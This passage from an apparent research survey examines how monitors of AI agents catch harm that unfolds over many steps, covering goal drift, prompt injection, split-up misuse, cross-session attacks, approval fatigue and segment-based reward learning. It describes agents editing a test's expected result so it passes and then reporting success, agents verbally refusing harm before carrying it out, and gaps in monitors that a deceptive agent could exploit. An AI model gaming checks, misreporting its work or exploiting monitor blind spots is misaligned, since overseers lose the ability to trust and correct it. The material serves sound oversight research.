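The researchers then cut off each unsafe run immediately after its first risky action. The best score fell to 64, mostly because the models classified unsafe runs as safe. The two tests used different proportions of safe and unsafe runs, so the size of the drop isn't exact, but a drop makes sense because many mistakes look minor until their consequences appear.

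### Drift that looks normal from close up

An agent can also move away from its instructions gradually. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this as harder to catch during a run than errors or repeated actions, because each action is plausible when it happens.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) measured drift in a simulated investment fund. Agents were told to maximise profit and then received messages in favour of low-emission companies. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to its goal almost perfectly. The other models then took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Several, including Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, carried on drifting. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the goal, so newer models may resist inherited drift better.

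After such a takeover, comparing each segment with the one before it would reveal little, as with a robot gripper that wears down slowly. The monitor has to compare each segment with the original instructions instead.

Another of their experiments shows a subtler failure. The agent had to favour low emissions for 32 steps and then switch to profit. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini, which had not switched properly, most models put each quarter's new money into profitable companies but never sold the old holdings. Suppose such an agent has $80 in the old companies and invests $20 of new money correctly. Every purchase in the latest segment is right, but 80% of the fund is still in the old companies. A monitor that reads only the agent's actions in that segment would pass it, so the monitor also needs to see the fund's current holdings.

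A reassuring early segment can mislead too. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) reports agents that refused a harmful request in words and later began carrying it out, often starting with a mild step such as inspecting a file. A reviewer who read only the refusal would count it as a success. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) describes a related problem, "constraint drift," in which a safety rule stops having any effect as work passes between agents. If the rule appears only in the first segment, a reviewer who sees only the tenth may not know about it.

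### Actions that are harmful only together

In the customer-data example, no single action is a mistake, so finding the worst step wouldn't help. Dhodapkar and Pishori built a monitor that instead carries a short description of the run from step to step. It records the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. The monitor uses this description and the type of task to estimate the chance of a violation in the next few steps.

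They tested it on 72 simulated runs, of which 38 contained a violation.

| Monitor | Violations caught | Harmless runs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language model judging each action alone | 53% | 38% |
| Language model also shown the last three actions | 58% | 47% |
| Carried-forward description | 95% | 12% |

The type of task may account for most of these results, so they may be weaker support for carrying information forward than they appear. Across all 357 runs in the study, agents committed violations in all 100 communication tasks and 80 of 100 data-handling tasks, but in only six of 157 technical tasks. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run without reading it would have caught 97% of the violations and flagged 12% of the harmless runs, almost exactly the same as the monitor.

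The labels are also crude because they came mainly from rules about which tools the agent used, much like the monitor's rules. An email could therefore count as a leak even if the agent had removed the customer data first, and the language models lost points whenever their verdicts conflicted with those rules. The study does show that a slightly wider view isn't a dependable fix, since showing the judge three more actions raised false alarms more than it raised detection.

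### The harm window

When harm builds up over many messages, an overseer needs to know whether and when a monitor flags the run. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) measure this with a **harm window**. The window opens when the agent first commits to a concretely harmful action and closes when it makes the tool call that carries out the overall goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window. An earlier flag interrupts an agent that hasn't yet done harm, and a later one comes after the damage.

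The benchmark has about 6,200 conversations between users, agents and tools, and it covers two kinds of misuse. In split-up misuse, a user divides a harmful goal among requests that each look innocuous. In prompt injection, outside text such as an email contains an instruction, and the agent follows it as though it came from the user. The conversations break down as follows:

- 1,165 with split-up requests, about half of them harmful and half harmless
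- 582 in which unrelated harmless requests separate the harmful ones
- 1,644 copies of harmful conversations that end with the agent refusing
- 2,828 in which the agent reads an injected instruction and either follows or ignores it.

A language model wrote the agents' messages and invented the tools' outputs, so no real system was involved.

Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations, 14 of them prompted language models and three based on ready-made safety classifiers. The table shows four of the prompted monitors, all using Google's open-weight Gemma 4 26B-A4B. AUC is the probability that a harmful conversation gets a higher peak score than a harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. The other columns use thresholds at which a monitor flags at most 10% of harmless conversations.

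| What the monitor reads and judges | Split-up: AUC | Split-up: flagged at any point | Split-up: first flag in window | Injection: AUC | Injection: first flag in window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's current message only | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 | 62% |
| The conversation so far, judging the requests | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 | – |
| The conversation so far, judging the agent's latest action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 | 95% |
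| Quotes that a first model picks out from the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 | 90% |

Judging the requests fails on injection because the harmless conversations also contain the injected instruction, but the agent ignores it. A monitor that reacts to alarming text can't tell harmful conversations from harmless ones, and no threshold kept this monitor's false alarm rate below 63%. Asking the same model about the agent's latest action instead raised its AUC from 0.52 to 0.99.

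On split-up misuse, the monitors that judge actions separate harmful from harmless conversations well, but their first flag falls inside the window in only 33–50% of harmful cases (36–54% with the model Qwen3.6 27B). Even these figures overstate the monitors' performance, because the researchers chose each threshold after seeing the results. When they fixed the threshold beforehand on separate harmless conversations, the figure for the monitor in the third row fell from 43% to 21%.

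### How a good score hides bad timing

AUC depends on a monitor's highest score in each conversation and does not depend on where that score occurs. Suppose a conversation has 40 messages and a harm window from message 25 to message 34. A monitor gives message 27 a score of 9 and every other message a lower score. The effect on AUC would be the same if the 9 had come at message 39, when the harm was already done.

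The threshold then determines when the monitor first flags the conversation. At a threshold of 7, the first flag comes at message 6, which is too early. At 8.5, it comes at message 27, inside the window. Raising the threshold can improve timing, but the monitor will miss any harmful conversation whose score peaks at 8. The best threshold for catching harmful runs may be quite different from the best one for stopping them at the right moment.

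Nearly all the badly timed flags in the benchmark were early. Late flags occurred in at most 3% of harmful conversations. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags and judged that 18 were on preparation, such as gathering information or drafting something the agent hadn't yet sent. Two were on steps that were arguably already harmful, and only one had no harmful content before it. Opening the window four messages sooner raised the share of well-timed flags by 14 to 27 percentage points.

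An overseer who wants a warning would want many of the flags that the benchmark marks as wrong. The start of the window is also uncertain. A language model chose it, and when a model from another company labelled 40 of the same conversations, it picked exactly the same message in 27.

However, a monitor that stops a run at the first sign of preparation will often stop one where the agent was about to decline anyway. In the copies where the agent refused at the point where the window would have opened, no harm followed, but the monitors that judge actions still flagged 28–48% of these conversations with most models.

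### Remembering earlier sessions

A harm window depends on everything relevant being in one record, which isn't true of activity spread over several sessions. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, tested three ways of reading such activity, all with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The test included 26 attacks, in an easier and a harder version, and 14 harmless cases that resembled attacks. In the easier version, at least one session of each attack looked harmful by itself. In the harder version, another model had reworded the user's messages to make the separate sessions look harmless.

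| What the judge read | Easier attacks caught | Harder attacks caught | Harmless lookalikes flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
| Every session in one long log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| A memory of up to 50 selected messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

The drop in the first row was expected because the rewording was designed to get past that judge. The second row is more informative because the long log contained all the evidence and fitted easily into the model's context, yet the model caught no more of the harder attacks than it did by reading sessions separately. As in the experiment with 20-message chunks, showing the model less worked better. The numbers are too small to tell how much better, and a judge from another company might behave differently.

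A service with many users has a harder problem, because nobody knows in advance which sessions belong together. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that looks for links between accounts while the agents are working. For each new request, it does the following:

1. An ordinary monitor scores the request for suspicion.
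2. The program turns the request into an embedding, finds the group of earlier requests most similar to it, and adds it to that group.
3. If the request looks suspicious, or the group has built up enough suspicion across sessions, a second model reads the most suspicious items in the group together.
4. The second model allows or refuses the request.

The researchers hid simulated cyberattacks, each spread over many accounts, among harmless conversations. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor with memory caught 81–87% of attacks and refused 2.4–3.1% of harmless conversations, while the ordinary monitor caught 75% and refused 2.7%. When the ratio was 100 to one, the monitor with memory caught 66% and the ordinary one 55%, and each refused about 1.5% of harmless conversations.

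Memory also made detection faster. At a looser setting with the heavier traffic, the 99th-percentile delay before detection fell from about 37 harmful turns to 25, though 25 turns may still be plenty of time to do damage.

Adding memory to the monitor barely changed the delay for about 99% of requests. Only the few that went to the second model took noticeably longer. Storage grew in proportion to the number of groups. False alarms are a more serious problem. In a stream with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, refusing 1.5% of the harmless ones means turning away about 400.

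Six people spent two months trying to defeat the monitor and found two weaknesses that matter for any system with a memory. Related requests sometimes landed in different groups, which delayed the review. Ambiguous items also stayed in memory too long and kept raising suspicion about later, innocent requests. Brown and colleagues responded by letting a request belong to several groups and by showing the second model only the most suspicious items, without duplicates. They say the resulting system helps against spread-out misuse but does not solve the problem.

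### Overlap, memory and a second reading

How much it helps to overlap segments depends on how many messages the harm spans. In Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, harm windows have a median length of two messages for injection and ten for split-up misuse. Cutting every 20 messages regardless of content would split a two-message window 5% of the time and a ten-message window 45% of the time. An overlap of ten messages would keep both whole. But some windows are as long as 60 messages, and the preparation that explains them starts before the window does. Overlap does even less for drift, because neighbouring segments look alike however much they share.

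Carrying information forward can link steps any distance apart in a run, provided that someone has decided what to carry. A spending total is easy to carry. To catch the customer-data leak, the monitor needs a note that the agent has read private records. To catch drift, it needs the original instructions and the current state of the work, such as the fund's holdings. An overseer can specify all of these in advance, but the monitor's memory will contain no evidence of a harm that nobody thought of.

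Choosing how long a monitor should keep information is difficult. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor, the recorded sensitivity of the data can rise but never fall, which is reasonable because an agent can't unread a password. As a result, their model predicts that every agent will commit a violation if it runs for long enough. On a run of several days, such a monitor might end up treating every action as suspicious. Discarding information sooner would reduce false alarms, but it would let a slow enough harm go unnoticed. The best compromise is probably to keep different information for different lengths of time, such as a record of password access for the whole run and a vague suspicion for an hour or so.

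A second pass over the whole run has the best chance of finding something unexpected because it doesn't need a list of things to remember. Doing it once, at the end of a 500-message run, means reading only 500 messages. Rereading everything so far after every 20 messages means reading 6,500, and doing so after every message means reading 125,250. But a single pass at the end comes too late to prevent anything, and Azarafrooz's long log shows that a model can miss the pattern even when it has all the evidence. None of these remedies can recover an action that the log didn't record.

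A company reviewing its own agents could sensibly give the monitor the original instructions with every segment, along with a short list of sensitive data and changed permissions carried forward from earlier segments. If the complete run fits in the monitor's context window, the monitor could also read it once at the end, using the list as a starting point.

### The privacy cost of linking sessions

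Linking sessions from different customers exposes more than linking the sessions of one company's coding agent, since that company already owns the records. Brown and colleagues' algorithm stores requests from all users, almost all of whom will have done nothing wrong. It compares each new request with what other people have asked, and can show a model excerpts from several accounts side by side.

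Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and treat its false alarms as an ethical problem as well as a technical one. Their refusal test supports this view, because a flag can send someone's conversation to a human reviewer even when the agent was going to decline the request. Memory makes this worse, because one ambiguous request can make later ones look more suspicious, including other people's.

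A provider could limit the intrusion by storing only requests that already look somewhat suspicious, deleting them after a fixed time, and letting people see the linked conversations only after the second model has flagged them. Each limit weakens the monitor. If every part of an attack looks ordinary, a system that stores only suspicious requests will have nothing to link. Whether the extra detection justifies the intrusion depends on the harm. In the heavier-traffic test, memory raised the share of attacks caught from 55% to 66%. That gain might justify linking accounts to stop serious cyberattacks, but linking them to catch minor rule violations would be hard to defend.

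## Can a unit be reviewed while the agent is still working?

Someone reading the finished login run can tell that step 9 was a single edit between two test runs because the record includes step 10. A monitor following the run live sees step 9 before step 10 exists, so it needs later steps to tell whether the edit starts another round of repairs or briefly interrupts the testing.

The monitor could wait for those steps, accepting a new phase only after two consecutive steps of the same new kind. It would then recognise "editing" at step 5 and "testing" at step 8, each one step late. But step 9 is a single edit followed by another test run, so the monitor would not recognise a new phase there. Its next boundary would be the start of the final report, at step 12.

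Delaying review matters little when a step is easy to undo, such as a test edit in a project under version control, but other steps are final. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent whose user asked it to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on a remote server, selected some by pattern and issued a command to delete them. A monitor that waited for the clean-up to end would report the deletion only after the branches were gone.

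Live review has the advantage that the agent's software can hold a proposed action before it runs. At that point a monitor can see the proposed action but not its result, so any boundary it draws there is provisional.

### When each trigger shows step 9

The table compares four triggers for a review on the login run.

| Trigger | When a reviewer first sees step 9 | State of the run by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
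| Every edit or command | Before step 9 runs, as the sixth request | Test unchanged |
| Every five steps | After step 10 | Tests passing |
| Change of phase, if a test edit counts as "editing" | Before step 9 runs | Test unchanged |
| Change of phase, if a test edit counts as "testing" | Before step 11 runs | Tests passing |
| Action with lasting consequences | Not during the run | Success reported |

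With fixed intervals, whether the reviewer sees step 9 in time is mostly luck. An interval of three steps would show it just before the tests ran again, but an interval of seven would never show it, because the run ends at step 12. The phase trigger depends on a label for which either choice would be reasonable. Only the first trigger is certain to show step 9 in time, but it also requires the reviewer to check five harmless actions first, and would require hundreds of such checks in a longer run.

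### How people respond to approval requests

In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing Claude Code's default approval requests with an automatic check for individual and team subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the requests. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, but the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

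Better evidence comes from a controlled test in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study, didn't tell them what it was measuring, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands, while the automatic check blocked 89% of them. The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue can't explain all the misses, since testers missed about five in six even early in a session. Careful developers may well do better, because the testers were working in a practice environment with nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product.

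Asking a reviewer to check fewer actions can therefore catch more of the dangerous ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion by modelling a reviewer who tires, and Anthropic's figures allow a rough version of the argument. Suppose a session has 100 actions, and one of them, equally likely to be at any point, is dangerous. A reviewer who sees all 100, and catches 17% of dangerous actions in the first half and 5% in the second, has an 11% chance of stopping it. If a filter passes on only ten actions, includes the dangerous one 90% of the time, and keeps the reviewer at the 17% rate, the chance rises to about 15%. Both chances are low, so the information in each request must matter as well.

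*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 80 volunteers who made 960 decisions. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the request looks harmless to anyone who hasn't seen the earlier steps.

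| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

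Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The last view's advantage over the log is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 with each view. In the login run, a request in the last view might read, "The login test failed in step 8. This edit changes the result it expects." That is much easier to judge than a bare request to edit a file, but at 33 seconds each, 50 such requests would take nearly half an hour.

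Many users turn approval requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved all actions in advance. In 31, the request was uninformative, often because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approval may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. The paper recommends showing whether an action can be undone and giving stronger warnings when it can't.

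People can also approve larger units. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask for one decision on a plan instead of one for every step. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people do read plans. However, nobody would object to the plan for the login run, which would be to find the fault, fix it and run the tests. Step 9 departs from that plan, so the agent's software would have to detect the departure and ask for approval again.

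Another compromise is to schedule checks during the task. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) calculates when to interrupt a user from the time needed to check the work, find an error, correct it and redo the later steps. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred these intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time. But the schedule minimises time rather than harm, so it might not place a check before an action that can't be undone.

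### Holding actions with lasting consequences

Anthropic's automatic check, called auto mode, sorts actions by how much damage they could do. Reading and searching files need no review. Edits inside the project folder also need none, because the user can inspect and reverse them later. A classifier checks shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and the launch of sub-agents, unless a narrow rule set by the user already allows them.

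The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons at more length about anything it flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the second stage cut wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4%. The full system missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In these cases it had usually identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent has to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system refers the decision to a person.

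Step 9 would never reach the classifier, because it is an edit inside the project. The default rules do block an agent that responds to a failed check by retrying with the check switched off, which is close to what the login agent did. If the agent later tried to push its work straight to the main branch, the classifier would review that push, but its input would include only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's comments so that they can't persuade the classifier to allow an action, and removes tool outputs because they may contain hostile instructions. The input would therefore show that the agent had edited a test between two test runs, but not that the first run had failed.

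An overseer could partly fix this by treating any change to how the agent's work is checked as having lasting consequences, even if the file is easy to restore. A developer who trusts a passing test that the agent edited may release faulty code before anyone restores the original.

### Fixed rules on a graph of actions

LivePlan, a system released in August 2026, uses phases to decide when a programming agent needs help. Fixed rules decide whether the agent is in trouble, and a language model, the advisor, only suggests what to do about it. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) designed the system to keep these jobs separate. In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, they argue that a model asked to do both tends to find a problem even when there is none.

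Each time the agent proposes an action, LivePlan does the following before the action runs:

1. It provisionally adds the action to a graph, in which each distinct action is a point and arrows show the order. Returning to an earlier action makes a loop.
2. It adds the action's phase to a sequence. The phases are navigation, reproducing the bug, patching and validation.
3. It checks both against its rules. Serious problems are skipping a phase, such as submitting a patch without testing it, and going round the same loop repeatedly. Lesser ones are returning to an earlier action and spending more than seven steps in a row in one phase.
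4. For a serious problem, it rejects the action, removes it from the graph and the sequence, and gives the agent advice. It does this at most five times in a row. For a lesser problem, it lets the action run and adds the advice afterwards.

The advisor writes new advice only if at least five steps have passed since it last did so. Otherwise, the advice is a prewritten message. The limit of seven steps came from earlier runs, in which the longest stretch in one phase averaged 5.6 steps when the agent succeeded and 7.6 when it failed. These averages are close, which is a good reason not to block an agent for slow progress alone.

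Liu and colleagues compared LivePlan with simpler monitors on the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software issues.

| Monitor | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21.8% | 13.2% | 52.5% |
| Fixed rules with prewritten advice | 25.0% | 18.9% | 54.2% |
| Advisor consulted every five steps | 28.8% | 26.1% | 54.5% |
| LivePlan | 34.1% | 28.4% | 58.0% |

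LivePlan did better partly because it spoiled fewer good runs. Of the tasks that the three agents had solved without help, they failed 2, 2 and 7 with LivePlan, compared with 16, 11 and 17 when the advisor stepped in every five steps. In one of the failures, the agent had found the faulty code at step 10, but the advisor wrongly told it to keep looking. The advisor suggested a patch five steps later, after the agent had decided to stop.

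Some of the gain may be chance, because an agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. On tasks where the unmonitored agent got the same result twice, LivePlan's improvement over no monitor was 3 to 10 points instead of 5 to 15. On those tasks, LivePlan with Gemini was only half a point ahead of the five-step advisor.

The login run includes every phase LivePlan requires before a submission, and none lasts long. The rule for repeated actions would probably apply at step 10, when the agent proposes to run the login test again, but it doesn't block anything. The rules are meant to catch wasted effort, so they can miss a change to the expected result, which makes a test pass with very little effort.

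### Asking a model at changing intervals

Wang, Ye and colleagues argue in *Cadence* (October 2026) that fixed rules miss errors of reasoning. When they ran LivePlan on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, the agent failed 152, and in 35 of those no rule applied. The agent had changed the wrong code, written a faulty repair or fixed only part of the problem, while following a normal-looking sequence of phases.

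The Cadence system has a language model read the steps since the last inspection and the action the agent is about to take. If the model lets the action run, it adds some advice, and the interval before the next inspection grows by two steps, up to a limit of 20. If it discards the action, the agent has to try again, and the interval returns to five steps. The table gives results for two coding agents, both running on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

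| Monitor | mini-swe-agent: solved | mini-swe-agent: monitor calls per task | Moatless: solved | Moatless: monitor calls per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.0% | – | 24.0% | – |
| LivePlan | 26.7% | 2.2 | 35.3% | 2.2 |
| Advice every five steps | 34.0% | 10.1 | 30.7% | 4.6 |
| Cadence | 42.3% | 5.9 | 39.7% | 4.0 |

Cadence's lead over LivePlan on Moatless is small enough to be chance. The two studies also have conflicting results on whether LivePlan beats advice every five steps. A likely reason is that mini-swe-agent does everything through shell commands, which are hard to sort into phases, while Moatless has 11 tools with clear purposes. A phase trigger therefore depends on how well its labels match the agent's tools.

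Cadence's changing interval mostly saves money and is not the main reason for its success. With the same two responses but an inspection every five steps, the agent solved 42.0% of tasks, almost the same as with the full system. Inspecting every three steps raised this to 45.7% but took twice as many model calls. The power to reject an action seems to matter more, since the agent solved only 35.0% with a version that could only advise.

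Cadence can also delay a review. In the login run, it would inspect step 5, find the agent making good progress and wait seven steps. By the next inspection, just before step 12, the agent had changed the test, passed it and started its report. On Moatless, which can make several tool calls in one turn, 23 failed runs ended before the first inspection. An agent that behaves well early gets less supervision later. This is reasonable for honest mistakes, but an agent that meant to misbehave could exploit it.

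Both studies measure how many tasks the agent solves and don't test for misconduct. They also use models well behind the current best, and the benefit may shrink as agents improve. Cadence added 25 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash but fewer than five with GPT-5-mini, a stronger coder that finished in about half as many steps.

### Closing a unit only after a check

The monitors above infer where a unit ends from the agent's actions. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, released in August, instead keep a unit open until a separate model has checked its result. They call this an audited state transition. Three roles take turns:

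1. A manager, which can't touch the computer, writes a contract for one subtask. The contract includes the goal, the tests for success and anything the agent must not do.
2. An executor carries out the contract in a fresh context, with up to 30 minutes for each round.
3. An auditor with read-only access inspects the files, programs or screen. It reports whether the subtask is complete and whether there are signs of tampering.
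4. The manager marks the work as completed only if the audit supports it, and then writes the next contract.

With the model Qwen 3.7-Plus, the system raised the pass rate on WeaveBench, a set of tasks that mix desktop applications and the command line, from 51.8% to 80.7%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which uses only the command line, the rate rose from 69.7% to 77.2%. The system used 2.3 times as many tokens on WeaveBench but 24% fewer on Terminal-Bench. It added planning, fresh contexts and auditing all at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the audits.

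In the login run, a contract to repair the login code would still be open after step 8, because the test had failed. A phase detector would have closed the "editing" segment at step 6 because the agent moved on. The auditor would not check step 9 until the executor's round ended, probably after step 12. If the contract requires only a passing test, the work is complete. If it also forbids changing expected results, the auditor can find the edit by comparing the test file with the original.

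An audit checks the outcome, so it can miss harm done along the way. The auditor here never reads the executor's actions, which the system discards after each round. An overseer who uses this design should keep the full log and hold irreversible actions for separate review, since an agent can do a lot of damage in 30 minutes.

### Conditions before and after a robot's skill

Robot engineers use a similar check for physical skills. A **precondition** must be true before a skill starts, and a **postcondition** must be true when it ends. *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) gives the example of picking up a cup. Before the robot moves, a vision-language model checks that the cup is on the table and within reach, and that the hand is empty. Afterwards it checks that the robot is holding the cup. If not, the robot corrects its record of the scene and makes a new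 plan.

The two kinds of failure call for different responses. In *Bridging Task Planning and Execution for Language-Conditioned Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), if a precondition isn't met, the robot goes straight back to planning without attempting the action. If the action ran but didn't work, the system may adjust how the robot makes contact and try again, or stop after a limited number of attempts.

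Some faults need attention before a skill ends. *FRAMES* (Periasami, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also gives each of a humanoid robot's skills failure conditions. About once a second, a model compares the current camera views and contact readings with those from the start of the skill, and it can stop the robot. It accepts a skill as successful only after a final check. In simulation, it detected 48 of 50 failures and accepted 46 of 50 successful runs. It recognised every dropped box and every attempt to lift the wrong one. In three of its four false alarms, it reported a collision when the robot's hands had come close to the box without touching it.

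A monitor that checks once a second will usually detect a falling cup only after it has landed, because the fall from a table to the floor takes about 0.4 seconds. Faster sensors can help. *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* describes a method that learns the normal range of force and position for each skill from demonstrations and flags departures from that range while the robot is moving.

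### What imposed units cost the agent

Contracts and required phases change how the agent works as well as how an overseer reads its record. In *Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories* (May 2026), Wang, Li and colleagues varied the number of subgoals given to an agent on Terminal-Bench 2. The pass rate rose as the number of subgoals increased to six, then fell as it increased further.

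They explain the pattern with an addition task in which an agent has to reach 100 through a series of subgoals, landing within 2 of each. Suppose each action adds between 8 and 12, and the agent has three actions per subgoal. A subgoal of 50 is too far, because three actions add at most 36, and a subgoal of 5 is too close, because even the smallest action overshoots it by 3. Subgoals of 25 work. The right size therefore depends on what the agent can do in one go, and it may have little to do with the size that suits a reviewer.

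An agent given a ten-step procedure for a scheduling problem kept revising its intermediate decisions and never finished. When given only the first three steps, it planned the rest itself and succeeded. This was a single task, but the more capable agents in the addition experiments also did best with fewer imposed stages, so a procedure written for one model could hold back a more capable successor.

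Imposing units on an agent can also encourage it to fake them. As the researchers gave a chart-reading agent more and more instructions that didn't fit the evidence, its rate of made-up answers rose from 20% to nearly 90%. In the login run, a rule that the agent can't leave "validation" until the tests pass might lead it to rewrite the test.

An overseer can avoid much of this downside by keeping review units out of the agent's instructions. A monitor can divide the log into phases and hold risky actions while the agent plans its own work. Audited contracts don't allow this because the agent receives its work one contract at a time. They therefore make the most sense when each piece of work depends on the previous one being right.

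## What does an agent learn when feedback is given by segment?

A rule can keep an agent in the "validation" phase until the tests pass, but it affects only that run. If training also rewards the agent each time the phase ends in a pass, the effect carries over to later runs. What the agent learns depends on where each rewarded segment begins and ends, and on what its score measures.

### Comparing two clips

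In the best-known early version of this, from 2017, Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which they preferred. The researchers then adjusted a reward model, a program that gives every step a number, until the preferred clip tended to have the higher total, and trained the agent on those numbers.

The Bradley–Terry formula connects the totals with the choices. If clips A and B have summed rewards *R*(A) and *R*(B), then

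probability that a person prefers A = exp(*R*(A)) ÷ [exp(*R*(A)) + exp(*R*(B))]

If two segments have equal total reward, the formula gives a 50% chance that a person prefers the first, and if the first leads by 2, the chance is 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make people's recorded choices most probable. Wang and colleagues use the same formula in *PRIMT*, where models replace the people and judge frames chosen partly at change points.

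*SP3O* (2026) analyses the trade-off in choosing clip length. Longer clips give the learner fewer and noisier data. If people have time to watch 1,000 steps, they can compare 50 pairs of 10-step clips but only 10 pairs of 50-step clips. With very short clips, people choose mostly by how promising the last moment looks, which they often misjudge.

### What the total leaves out

Suppose a robot gets 50 points for putting a cup on a shelf, loses 50 for dropping it, and loses 1 for every other step. Two clips start from the same position, three steps from success. In clip A, the robot carries the cup to the edge of the shelf. In clip B, its grip slips, and by the end nothing can stop the cup from falling. Each clip lasts two steps and totals −2, so the formula predicts that people will choose between them at random.

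Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge a clip by its regret, or how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results,

regret = best total possible from the start − (reward during the clip + best total possible from the end)

| Clip | Reward during the clip | Best total from the start | Best total from the end | Regret |
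| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: cup at the shelf | −2 | 48 | 50 | 0 |
| B: cup about to fall | −2 | 48 | −50 | 100 |

The regret model uses the same kind of formula but favours the clip with lower regret, so it predicts that almost everyone will choose A.

Summed reward has another weakness when the clips being compared are equally long. Adding 2 to the reward for every step raises both totals by the same amount and leaves the predicted choice unchanged, so the fitted model could give +1 per step where the true reward is −1. An agent trained on that model may do best by never reaching the goal, even though the true reward favors reaching it quickly.

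Knox and colleagues tested both models on people recruited online, who learned a game in which a delivery van earns or loses money and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average prediction error (cross-entropy loss, where lower is better) was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people actually made. Regret therefore predicted better but still left most of the variation unexplained.

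The regret model also produced good driving more often when there were few preferences to learn from. With plenty of data, both models led to nearly optimal driving. The regret model assumes that people can recognise a good decision, which is less likely to be true of a reviewer who doesn't know the task.

Summed reward remains common because it is simpler and has more research behind it, according to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). But if people choose by regret, the number fitted to each step measures how good the decision was, while training uses it as a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies the consequences of that mistake. People's choices can also depart from the true reward for other reasons. In a five-person study in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), most people sometimes preferred the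 clip with the lower total reward, because efficient movement can look clumsy.

### A thumbs-up or a number

A reviewer can also score each segment separately. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) proves that dividing a run into more segments greatly speeds up learning when the reviewer gives each segment only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but hardly helps when the reviewer reports each segment's total reward.

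This happens because a long, mostly good segment gets a thumbs-up almost regardless of any one step. In the paper's model, a segment with a total reward of 10 gets a thumbs-down about 5 times in 100,000, and one with a total of 9 about 12 times. A learner would need a huge number of verdicts to detect the lost point. In a short segment, a drop from 2 to 1 raises the chance of a thumbs-down from 12% to 27%. The proof assumes segments of equal length and a reviewer whose verdicts follow the reward, but it is still a good reason to avoid pass-or-fail verdicts on long phases.

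### From the final result to each subgoal

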